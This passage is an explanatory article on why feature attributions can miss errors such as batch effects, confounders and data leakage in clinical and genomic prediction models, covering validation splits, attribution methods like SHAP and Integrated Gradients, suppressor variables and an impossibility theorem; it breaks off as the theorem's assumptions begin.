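# Why feature attributions can miss errors learned by clinical and genomic models, and what better debugging tools would have to do

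## The claim about gene attributions, and the background it needs

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model does. A feature is one input to the model, such as the measured activity of one gene, one laboratory value or one pixel. An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction, as defined by the method used. Medical researchers use attributions partly to look for new biology and partly for debugging, which means checking whether a model relies on something it should not. In 2020, Ethan Weinberger, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued that this debugging is much harder when the features are genes than when they are parts of an image.

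Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) is an aggressive blood cancer, and patients differ widely in which drugs work for them. Weinberger and colleagues trained a neural network that uses the activity of thousands of genes in a patient's sample to predict how well the drug dasatinib would act on that sample. Even if such a network predicts well, its developers would want to know whether it has learned something about leukaemia or about how a laboratory handled the blood.

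The way blood is handled before testing can produce a signal that looks like disease. Fred Hutch's *The FedEx factor* (2014) describes how Heidi Dvinge, Robert Bradley and their colleagues searched public data on nearly 600 leukaemia patients and found very high levels of malformed RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. For a couple of months they believed they had found a clue to how leukaemias arise. But the signal was missing from one data set, which came from a centre that processed patients' blood on the spot. The team then took blood from four healthy people, divided it into small tubes and left some on the bench for up to 48 hours. Within eight hours the healthy blood showed the supposed leukaemia signal. Patients' samples had often spent a day or more with a courier, while laboratories had usually processed healthy volunteers'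 blood at once.

In the published version, *Sample processing obscures cancer-specific alterations in leukemic transcriptomes*, Dvinge, Ries and colleagues (2014) attribute up to 40% of the differences between leukaemia and normal samples to this delay. Of more than 400 RNA variants that had looked specific to leukaemia, over 300 also appeared in healthy blood after a 24-hour delay. They also found that the standard RNA quality score stayed normal throughout, so a routine check would have missed the problem.

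They compared leukaemia with healthy blood, not patients who respond to a drug with patients who don't. A drug-response model could still learn the same artefact if one hospital shipped its samples overnight and also treated more patients whose cancer had come back and no longer responded to drugs.

### Gene expression data and black-box models

A gene is active, or "expressed", when the cell copies it into RNA, and sequencing machines count the copies. The result is a table with a row for each patient and a column for each gene, usually with far more columns than rows. Beat AML, a large public collection of leukaemia data, covers 26,086 genes in 461 patients. When *Prediction model for drug response of acute myeloid leukemia patients* used the data, 337 patients had both RNA and drug-response records, or about 77 genes per usable patient. With so many genes and so few patients, some genes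 will track the drug response by chance.

The columns are also strongly correlated, because genes that serve the same process or the same type of cell tend to rise and fall together. In *A Next Generation Connectivity Map*, Subramanian, Narayan and colleagues (2017) calculated from 12,031 expression profiles that 1,000 well-chosen genes were enough to recover 82% of the information in the full set. Many different selections of genes can therefore support nearly the same predictions. An artefact also seldom affects only one column. Hours of storage change the expression levels of thousands of genes, and a network can use a little information from each of them.

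A black-box model is too complex for a person to follow from input to output, even when all its internal numbers are visible. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (Watson, 2021) gives the typical case as a long chain of nonlinear steps with thousands or millions of parameters. The leukaemia network had only two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, according to the *Supplement to Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*. But with 15,000 genes as input, the first layer of a network like this has more than seven million weights, and nobody could identify a drug mechanism or the effect of a courier's delay by reading them.

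Attributions reduce all this to one number per gene for each patient. If the network predicts that a patient's cells will resist the drug, one gene might get a large positive score for pushing the prediction towards resistance and another a small negative score for pushing it away. Methods differ in how they define this push. A gene's global importance is the average size of its scores over all patients, and researchers often publish lists of genes ranked this way. *Recent advances in deep learning for leukemia diagnosis*, a 2026 review, cites one for a model of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. CEACAM19, PIGP, MKL1 and IGF1R are among the influential genes, and anyone who suspects an error in the model has to work from names like these.

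### Batch effects, confounders and erroneous patterns

A batch effect is a difference between samples caused by when, where or how a laboratory processed them. Silva, Daubry and colleagues (2026), in *Ficoll-based isolation biases the profiling of immune cells and leukemic blasts*, produced one on purpose. They split each AML patient's blood sample in half, then isolated the white cells from one half by bursting the red cells and from the other by spinning it over a dense solution called Ficoll, a common practice in research biobanks. They could sequence RNA from only five patients, yet 1,136 genes differed in activity between the halves. CD34 and FLT3, two well-known leukaemia genes, looked more active after Ficoll, although the cancer cells themselves had barely changed. Ficoll had removed many of the other white cells, whose RNA would otherwise have diluted the RNA from the cancer cells.

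Not every change of procedure has such an effect. In *Performances of Targeted RNA Sequencing for the Analysis of Fusion Transcripts*, using a different RNA extraction method changed the measurements for 20 of the panel's 1,385 genes, and preparing and sequencing the samples on different days changed none. The extraction comparison used only four samples per method, so it could have missed smaller shifts.

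Differences between institutions can be much larger. Tercan (2026), in *Robust predictors for drug response of patients with acute myeloid leukemia*, combined Beat AML with 163 samples from another leukaemia cohort, prepared with different sequencing kits. The main axis of variation in the combined data separated the two cohorts, and Tercan concludes that the batch effect outweighs the biology the patients share. For most drugs, standard classifiers trained on Beat AML tended to put all the patients from the other cohort in one class. The batch effect is probably not the only cause, because drug sensitivity was measured on a different scale in the second cohort, and the same classifiers had already done badly within Beat AML whenever one kind of response was rare.

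Within a single training set, a batch effect is mostly noise if it is unrelated to the label, the outcome that the model has to predict. Silva and colleagues, for instance, found that the choice between Ficoll and red-cell bursting made little difference to how cultured leukaemia cells responded to chemotherapy. A batch effect becomes dangerous when the processing is correlated with the label. This can happen through a confounder, something that affects both the features and the label, so that the features predict the label for the wrong reason. In the storage case, the confounder was the place where people gave blood, which determined both how long the tube waited and whether the donor was likely to be a patient or a healthy volunteer.

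A model trained on such data can learn to rely on an erroneous pattern, meaning one that holds in the training data but not for the medical question the model should answer. Watson retells a well-known example in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did survive more often in the hospital records, because emergency doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs intensive care would have put these patients in grave danger.

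Watson counts this as overfitting, using the term broadly for learning any association that fails to carry over to a new setting. More narrowly, overfitting means fitting chance coincidences in the training sample. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital quickly reveals this narrower kind, because the coincidences don't recur. But the asthma pattern would recur, because doctors would still send asthmatics to intensive care, so the model would still score well.

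A predictor can also be valid without causing the outcome. Tercan found the gene LILRB1 in 9 of 74 drug-response classifiers, more often than almost any other gene. It is a marker of leukaemias that resemble monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Suppose that LILRB1 has no effect on the response to any drug, but the cell type has a large one. High LILRB1 activity would still be a good reason to expect a certain response, even in a new hospital.

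Suppressors are harder to deal with because they can look just like errors. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the label but that a good model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Dvinge and colleagues identified 27 changes in how cells cut and join their RNA that indicate how long a blood sample has been stored, and researchers can use these markers to correct for the delay. A network could learn a similar correction. It might rely on a gene that responds to both the disease and storage, and use a second gene that responds only to storage to subtract the storage effect. The second gene would then receive a sizeable attribution, and a developer looking for storage artefacts would mistake it for an error, even though the model is using it to correct for storage.

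### The argument of Weinberger, Janizek and Lee

The argument appears in the Broader Impact section of *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, a paper whose main subject is a training method that relates each gene's importance to known facts about that gene. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. In real use, data do not divide neatly into training and test sets.
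2. Attributions can expose an error when a person can see whether they make sense, as with images.
3. With individual genes, a person cannot readily do this; the task is "much more difficult".
4. Therefore, tools should explain a feature's importance through something that people can judge.

The authors offer this as a reasoned belief, not as an experimental result, and each premise needs its own test.

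The premise about data matters because a developer with the right test set might not need explanations at all. A network that depends on storage time would be less accurate on samples from a hospital that processes all blood immediately, but developers often have no such samples. The preparation of the leukaemia data suggests that cleaning does not reliably solve the problem either. The *Supplement to Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* gives "noise and batch effects" as the reason for this preparation and lists five steps: adjusting the counts for gene length and sequencing depth, dropping genes that do not code for proteins, dropping genes with mostly zero readings, taking logarithms, and rescaling every gene to the same average and spread. None of these steps uses a record of hospital, date or storage time. If samples from one hospital had high readings on a few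 hundred genes for technical reasons, those readings would still be high afterwards.

Attributions are appealing for images because even a layperson can use them to spot some errors. For example, a heat map of a chest X-ray might highlight a hospital's printed marker in the corner rather than the lungs. Watson draws a related contrast between a small child, who can sort pictures of animals, and experts, who generally cannot predict a patient's health by looking at a genetic sequence. But this contrast is about raw data, whereas the premise about genes is about attributions. Biologists know what many genes do, and a specialist may well notice an unexpected gene near the top of a list of attributions.

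A faulty model may still produce a gene list with nothing odd in it. *Dynamic multimodal survival prediction in multiple myeloma integrating gene expression*, a paper on another blood cancer, describes the top risk genes named in its text as all having "established relevance" to the disease. That may be right. But a model that had only learned to recognise Ficoll-treated samples could rank FLT3 and CD34 highly, and a leukaemia specialist would probably find that reassuring.

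The premises alone do not show that the remedy in the conclusion is the one to choose. A developer who suspects storage time could compare the network's predictions with the shipping records, if anyone kept them, without examining the genes. Explanations that people can judge are most valuable when nobody yet knows what to suspect. Researchers are still looking for alternatives to gene-by-gene scores, as in *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction: Beyond Univariate Feature Attributions* (Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), where "univariate" means one feature at a time.

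## When held-out data are missing or share the error

Most developers of medical models can hold out some data from training to estimate performance, as Weinberger and colleagues did with their leukaemia data. The premise of their argument, that real-world data "cannot simply be divided into training and test sets", is therefore too strong if taken literally. It is more convincing as a warning that such a split may reveal little. Developers usually draw the held-out data at random from the same source as the training data. Testing on held-out data can fail to expose an error when there are too few patients to spare, when an outside auditor has the finished model but not its training data, when the held-out patients carry the same confounder as the training patients, or when information about the held-out patients has leaked into training.

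### Too few patients, or no access to the training data

Weinberger and colleagues had dasatinib results for 217 patients. They trained on 80% of them and divided the rest between choosing the model's settings and testing it, which left about 22 test patients in each of five splits. Their method had an average error of 0.786, compared with 0.838 for the best ordinary network, but the standard errors were 0.065 and 0.070, so these results don't establish which is better. For a yes-or-no prediction, 15 correct answers out of 22 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 85%.

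When a data set is small, developers usually use cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. This uses every patient, but they all still come from the same source.

Small studies also tend to report the best results. Researchers often measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *From biomarker discovery to prediction models*, a 2026 review of early tests for diabetes in pregnancy, finds that the panels with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.95 came from only 100 to 205 pregnancies. *Stool Studies Don't Pass the Sniff Test* (Quinn, 2021) reviewed 102 studies that used gut microbes to classify patients and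 found that larger studies tended to report lower AUCs. All else being equal, more data should make a model better, so some of the high scores in small studies are probably due to luck or selective publication.

A hospital that buys a finished model may have plenty of its own patients to test it on, but it can't check whether disease was correlated with scanner in the training data. If it tests the model on a public dataset, it can't rule out that the developer trained on some of the same cases.

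Sometimes auditors don't even have the model. Alex DeGrave, a University of Washington computer scientist who examined COVID-19 models, explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers released instructions for building their models instead of the trained models. Because training involves randomness, the same instructions can produce a range of models, so DeGrave's team built hundreds of substitutes to cover that range. Outside COVID-19 research, *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, a 2026 review, found no public code or shared models in any of 44 studies.

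### A random split that keeps the confounder

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 patients to a data set. The disease is present in 80 patients at the first hospital and 20 at the second, and the hospitals use different scanners. A model that recognises only the scanner will classify everyone from the first hospital as ill and everyone from the second as healthy. It will classify 80 patients correctly at each hospital, so its accuracy will be 80%. It will also score about 80% on a random held-out split, because the held-out patients come from the same two hospitals. A larger test set from these hospitals would measure that accuracy more precisely but would not reveal that the model relies on the scanner.

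A third hospital, which has the same scanner as the first, starts using the model. The model labels every patient there ill, so its accuracy equals the hospital's disease rate. If 10% of patients have the disease, the accuracy is 10%. But if 80% have it, the accuracy is 80% again, and the external test looks like a success. If the third hospital instead had the second hospital's scanner and a disease rate of 10%, the model would label everyone healthy and be 90% accurate.

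The AUC would be 0.5 in all of these cases because the model gives every patient at the third hospital the same score. It would also be 0.5 within each of the two original hospitals, so a developer who knows which hospital each patient came from could detect the model's error without external data by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana,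 its AUC was 0.815. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem.

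Hospitals differ in many ways besides their disease rates. To isolate the effect of those rates, Zech and colleagues built five data sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out data from both | AUC in Indiana |
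|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out score rose as the hospitals' disease rates moved apart, while the score on the Indiana data fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the AUCs overlap.

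A model can also rely on which hospital a patient came from and still learn something about the disease. The network trained on the original data from both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on either hospital alone, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. The most misleading part was the estimated AUC of 0.931, which a buyer in Indiana might have taken at face value.

The early COVID-19 models had even worse data. Their developers had typically taken all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). (Janizek and Lee also made the claim about genes, with a third author.) The rebuilt data set combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites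 with more than 112,000 images without COVID-19 from the NIH. Any difference between the sources, however trivial, then predicted the disease perfectly.

The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. The team considered other explanations, but the gap remained with simpler models and when the only COVID-19 cases tested were those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. Attribution heat maps often highlighted the left and right markers. When the team swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold.

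Models trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other data set, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected these data to be safer because both classes came from the same region. The Spanish positives and negatives came from separate collections, one from a single hospital and the other from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

This problem also occurs in genomic data. Bacteria copy their whole genome when they divide, so members of a strain share many variants, and a random split will put close relatives in both the training and held-out sets. A model can then predict antibiotic resistance by recognising the strain. *Whole-genome phenotype prediction with machine learning* (James, Williamson et al., 2025) cites work in which removing every variant known to cause the trait did not meaningfully change a model's accuracy. High held-out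 accuracy on such data is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the causal genes.

### Information that leaks across the split

Leakage can make a model look accurate when it has learned nothing about the outcome. In a dataset of 100 patients and 15,000 genes unrelated to drug response, about 150 genes will still correlate with response at the 1% significance level by chance. If a developer selects those genes using all 100 patients and then sets 20 aside for testing, the selection already reflects the outcomes of those 20. The model will seem to predict their responses but would fail on new patients. Selecting genes using only the 80 training patients avoids this.

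Besides gene selection, *Public omics data reuse in gastric cancer*, a 2026 review, lists normalisation, batch correction, the choice of cutoffs and the tuning of a model's settings as steps that can leak information from the validation data into the model. Developers use batch correction to remove artefacts, but it can introduce this error itself. According to *Biomarker-based machine learning for malignant transformation in oral potentially malignant disorders*, another 2026 review, one team corrected for batches and selected genes on its entire pooled data set before it began cross-validation.

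Quinn's review gives an idea of how common such mistakes are. Only 21 of the 102 microbiome studies set aside a test set from their own patients, and in 7 of these the test data influenced the choice of features. Of the remaining 14, 11 reported the AUC for the test set, and one more study replicated an earlier classifier, so 12 studies (12%) had a result on an independent test set. The other studies reported AUCs that were higher by somewhere between 2 and 11 points. Quinn did all the screening and grading alone and included only studies with an AUC in the abstract, so the exact percentage may not hold for the whole field.

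Newer reviews of other fields find similar problems. In *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026), more than 60% of the 40 studies selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data. In *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (2026), only 11 of the 59 studies stated that they had kept such steps within the training data.

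Leakage is easier to detect than a confounder because testing the model on new patients from the same hospital is enough to expose it, provided their data played no part in building the model.

### How often developers use external data

External data come from a hospital, laboratory or period that contributed nothing to training. Quinn's 12% figure includes studies whose test sets came from the same group of patients as the training data, though it is sometimes mistaken for the share that used external data. Only 8% of the studies used a separately collected group. Lewandowski (2026), in *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science*, still cites the 12% figure and a later review of 100 studies, which found that independent tests were often inadequately reported. She also gives the retracted cancer microbiome classifiers as an example of models learning an artefact.

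External tests remain uncommon in most of the fields that reviewers have examined since 2025. In the breast cancer review, only one of the 59 studies trained a complete model on one group of patients and tested it unchanged on another. The figure was 3 of 44 in mental health monitoring and 7 of 40 in aortic dissection, where all seven external groups were small. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a 2025 review of work on cervical cancer, found 20 studies with external validation, or 13%. In *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (2025), 21 of 97 models had an external test, and all 21 were traditional regression models. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), on intensive care, found the highest share, one third. Most of those tests used public databases, which may be why they were more common there.

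When developers do run an external test, performance often falls, but not always. The kidney models typically lost 0.05 to 0.1 in AUC. *Toward AI-Driven Detection of Asymptomatic Chronic Conditions from Stool Metagenomics* (2026) compares internal and external AUCs for four gut microbiome classifiers. AUC fell for three, from 0.90 to 0.82, from 0.945 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.73, and rose from 0.85 to 0.86 for the fourth. In *Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia*, a method for recognising schizophrenia from brain scans was 73% accurate at one site but 55% accurate at another, which was not significantly better than chance. But *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* used routine records of 6,452 patients from three Dutch organisations and found AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 both within and between organisations.

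### Splitting by site, batch or date

Much of this evidence supports using better splits, which a developer can often make without collecting new data. If the records give the site, batch or date of each sample, the developer can hold out whole groups as the test set. In leave-one-site-out testing with five hospitals, the developer trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each hospital has been the test hospital once. Each time, the developer has to redo every step that learns from the data, including gene selection and batch correction, using only the four training hospitals. A model that has learned to tell those four apart by their scanners or couriers gains little from this at the fifth, so its score there should drop. For an error that changes over time, such as one caused by a new sequencing kit, the developer can train on earlier patients and test on later ones.

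Testing on a left-out data set works for omics data too. In *Identification of microbial markers associated with lung cancer*, leaving out one gut microbiome data set at a time gave an average AUC of 0.66, with individual data sets ranging from 0.62 to 0.74. This score is modest, but it is a more realistic guide to how the classifier would do in a new study.

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested models in several ways on data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs. The models used 217 facts about each patient to predict which of 1,513 people with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among patients who reached remission and the accuracy among those who didn't, for which guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.72 on the patients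 they had trained on and 0.60 in cross-validation within a trial. When trained on one trial and tested on another, they averaged 0.54, and only 3 of the 20 pairings beat chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, suggest that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients, a simpler explanation than each model having learned something peculiar to its own trial. They pooled 18 trials and drew training and test patients at random, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 predictors and about as many patients as Chekroud's team had, the same type of model averaged 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, the average fell to 0.54. When they used the 33 predictors and left out one trial at a time, 16 of the 18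 results were within the range they would expect from random samples of the same size.

But having too many predictors does not explain why the original models scored 0.60 within a trial, where they had even fewer patients to learn from. Part of the reason may be that Chekroud's team picked the best of 400 combinations of settings using the same cross-validation that produced the 0.60, which would have inflated the score somewhat. The schizophrenia trials are good evidence that a test within one study can be too optimistic. They are weaker evidence that the models relied on erroneous patterns, because different patients, different definitions of the label and overfitting can also lower a score on new data.

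Leave-one-site-out testing is impossible with data from only one hospital, although there may be smaller groups within it to hold out. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was in inverted colours. The team noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. They could have split the data by department, but they would have needed to think of that grouping first.

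Two hospitals are not enough either. In the example with the two scanners, each round of training would include only one scanner, so the model could not learn the difference between them. The test would evaluate two single-hospital models that don't make the error, but the developer plans to release a model trained on both hospitals, which does make it.

In other data sets, site and disease are inseparable. If one source supplies every COVID-19 image and no negative cases, leaving out that source removes every positive case from training and leaves only positive cases in the test set. Reanalyzing the data can't fix this. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each institution in a study collect both positive and negative cases.

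Errors that every site shares are the hardest to catch. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who need it most. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at both the original hospitals and new ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, part of a good external score may come from that relationship rather than from signs of disease in the lungs.

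Held-out data could also share the error caused by the delayed leukaemia samples. If every hospital sent patients' blood by courier but processed volunteers' blood at once, storage time would predict leukaemia everywhere, and leaving out one hospital at a time would not lower the model's score. A developer with records of storage times would have to compare patients' and volunteers' samples that had been stored for the same length of time.

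## What an attribution score measures

A developer may use attributions to look for an error that no test set can reveal. Scores from different attribution methods measure different things, so the choice of method affects which errors the developer can find.

### Four ways to calculate an attribution

Write f for the model, x for one patient's measurements and xⱼ for the activity of gene j in that patient. The simplest attribution, φⱼ, is the gradient:

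φⱼ = ∂f(x) / ∂xⱼ

The gradient for gene j is the rate at which the model's output for a patient changes when the gene's value changes slightly and all other genes stay the same. It describes the model only for inputs very close to that patient's. The outputs of many networks level off when the evidence is strong, so a gene that helped push a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 99% may have a gradient of almost zero.

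Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by comparing the patient with a baseline, x′, which is a reference input such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017):

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ] dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient. The integral is the average gradient for gene j along that line, and the formula multiplies this average by the difference between the patient's and baseline values for that gene.

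A single baseline is hard to choose. If it is a black image, every black pixel scores zero because xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero, even when the blackness matters. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore average over many baselines, a method they call expected gradients:

φⱼ = E[(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ]

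E stands for the average over baselines x′ drawn at random from the data and values of α drawn at random between 0 and 1.

SHAP borrows its formula from game theory, where a Shapley value is one player's fair share of what a team has won. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The formula is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

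Here p is the number of genes, S is a set of genes without gene j, and |S| is the number of genes in S. The sum Σ runs over all such sets, S ∪ {j} is S with gene j added, and the exclamation mark is a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The value v(S) is the model's average output when the genes in S have the patient's values and all the others have values from the baseline data. The formula is equivalent to switching the genes from baseline values to the patient's values one at a time, recording how much the output changes when gene j switches, and averaging that change over every possible order. With thousands of genes there are too many orders to try, so software estimates the average from a sample.

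Suppose a model multiplies the activities of two genes. Both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the patient, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Changing either gene alone leaves the output at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1. Shapley values average over both orders, so each gene gets 0.5. Integrated Gradients also gives each gene 0.5. The gradient at the patient's values is 1 for each gene, and these sum to 2, twice the actual change in output.

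An attribution method is complete if the attributions for a patient always add up to the model's output for that patient minus its average output on the baseline data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete, but the gradient is not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) combines completeness with linearity. Linearity requires that when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each gene, each gene's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

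These two properties settle the answer for a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ, where b is a constant and each w is a weight. By linearity, gene j's attribution is what it would be in a model consisting only of wⱼxⱼ. By completeness, it must then equal the output minus the average output, wⱼxⱼ − wⱼmⱼ, where mⱼ is the gene's average in the baseline data. So:

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

In a linear model, a gene's attribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. A gene with a weight of 0.5 that is two units above average has an attribution of 1. SHAP gives this result whenever the genes are independent. When they are correlated, only marginal SHAP, the version in most software, still gives it. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing genes without regard to the known ones, while conditional SHAP uses values typical of patients who match on the known genes.

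### An artefact spread over 400 genes

A hypothetical linear model scores blood samples for a disease using 10,000 genes, with the average healthy sample as the baseline. RNA degrades as blood sits, and in this example the patients' samples sat longer than the healthy ones.

| Genes | Number | Average contribution of each gene to a patient's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine disease genes | 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
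| Genes sensitive to RNA degradation | 400 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| All other genes | 9,580 | 0 | 0 |

Each gene's contribution also varies at random from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a typical patient, the weakest of the 20 genuine disease genes contributes about 0.08 and the strongest of the other 9,980 genes about 0.04. The top 20 genes are therefore all genuine disease genes, and any specialist would approve of the list, even though the artefact supplies 4.0 of the 6.0 points.

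A longer list helps little. If the random variation is independent between genes, the top 100 would include the 20 genuine genes, about 25 of the degradation genes and about 55 others by chance.

The model performs far worse at a new hospital that processes blood immediately. Healthy samples average 0 points and the study's patients averaged 6, so the developer set the cutoff at 3. Random variation across 10,000 genes gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, so the model misses about one patient in 700 in the original study. At the new hospital, the degradation genes contribute nothing, so the average patient scores 2 and the model misses about 84% of patients.

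A developer who adds up the attributions of the top 20 genes will get only 2.0 and, by completeness, will notice that the other 4.0 points come from somewhere else. That gap is a clue, but it would also appear in a sound model of a disease that hundreds of genes influence slightly. A statistical test on the 400 genes as a group would easily detect them, provided someone had a reason to group them.

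The example depends on the artefact being spread across many genes, each with a small contribution. If the same 4.0 points came from ten genes, each would contribute 0.4 and they would rank as the top ten. The left and right markers that DeGrave and colleagues saw in their heat maps were a concentrated artefact like this.

### Features that only cancel noise

A high score can mislead as well when the gene is a suppressor. Let y be the patient's true status, +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and let d be a disturbance unrelated to the disease, such as storage time in a study where everyone's blood waited equally long on average. One gene responds to both, so its activity is x₁ = y + d. Another responds only to storage, so x₂ = d. The best model subtracts one from the other:

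x₁ − x₂ = y + d − d = y

This model is always right, and it gives the suppressor, x₂, as large a weight as x₁. For an ill patient with d = 3, the attributions are +4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. If d follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3, the global importance is about 2.5 for x₁ and 2.4 for x₂. Removing x₂ would reduce the model's accuracy from 100% to 63%.

A suppressor can get a large weight even when it cancels only part of the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights when both features contain correlated noise. The suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the noise variance is 0.8 in the informative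 feature and 0.5 in the suppressor, and the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists popular methods that give suppressors a nonzero score, including gradients, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ a nonzero score because x₂ changes the expected output once x₁ is known, even though x₂ alone does not. The Shapley formula credits x₂ with half of that change.

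In one medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high. A reviewer who saw age near the top of the list of attributions might accuse the model of age bias.

A high score for a storage-sensitive gene therefore has at least three possible explanations. The patients' samples may have waited longer for processing than the other samples, so the model uses storage as a sign of disease. The model may be using the gene to subtract the effect of storage. Or the gene may respond to the disease as well as to storage. A model that uses storage as a sign of disease will fail at a hospital that processes samples faster, while one that subtracts the effect of storage may do better there with the gene than without it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) draws the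 same contrast between confounders and suppressors, and tests it with watermarks on photographs.

An attribution method can describe a model correctly even if a high score doesn't imply a statistical association with the label, though Haufe and colleagues conclude that such a method can't help to find confounders. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label. The large score for x₂ is correct as a measure of influence, because replacing x₂ in the data file with another patient's value would change the prediction. The score doesn't show that x₂ predicts disease.

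A developer who has the training data can check for that association separately. Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor in their linear-model example has zero covariance with the model's output. But a gene that the model ignores can still have nonzero covariance with the output. Covariance also can't distinguish a confounded gene from a genuine one, because both are associated with the disease in the training data.

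### The impossibility theorem

In a linear model, attributions reveal the weights. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for more flexible models, attributions from a complete and linear method may be no better than guessing for learning how the model responds to a feature.

Suppose a developer suspects that a network reacts to a gene it should ignore. The developer must use one patient's attributions to decide whether a small rise in that gene's level leaves the output constant or changes it by at least a certain amount. Specificity is the chance of recognising a constant output, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising a change, each measured on the model where the developer's rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, while always answering "it changes" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both ways of guessing give a sum of 1, and the theorem states that no rule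 based on the attributions can give a higher sum.

The proof makes three assumptions:

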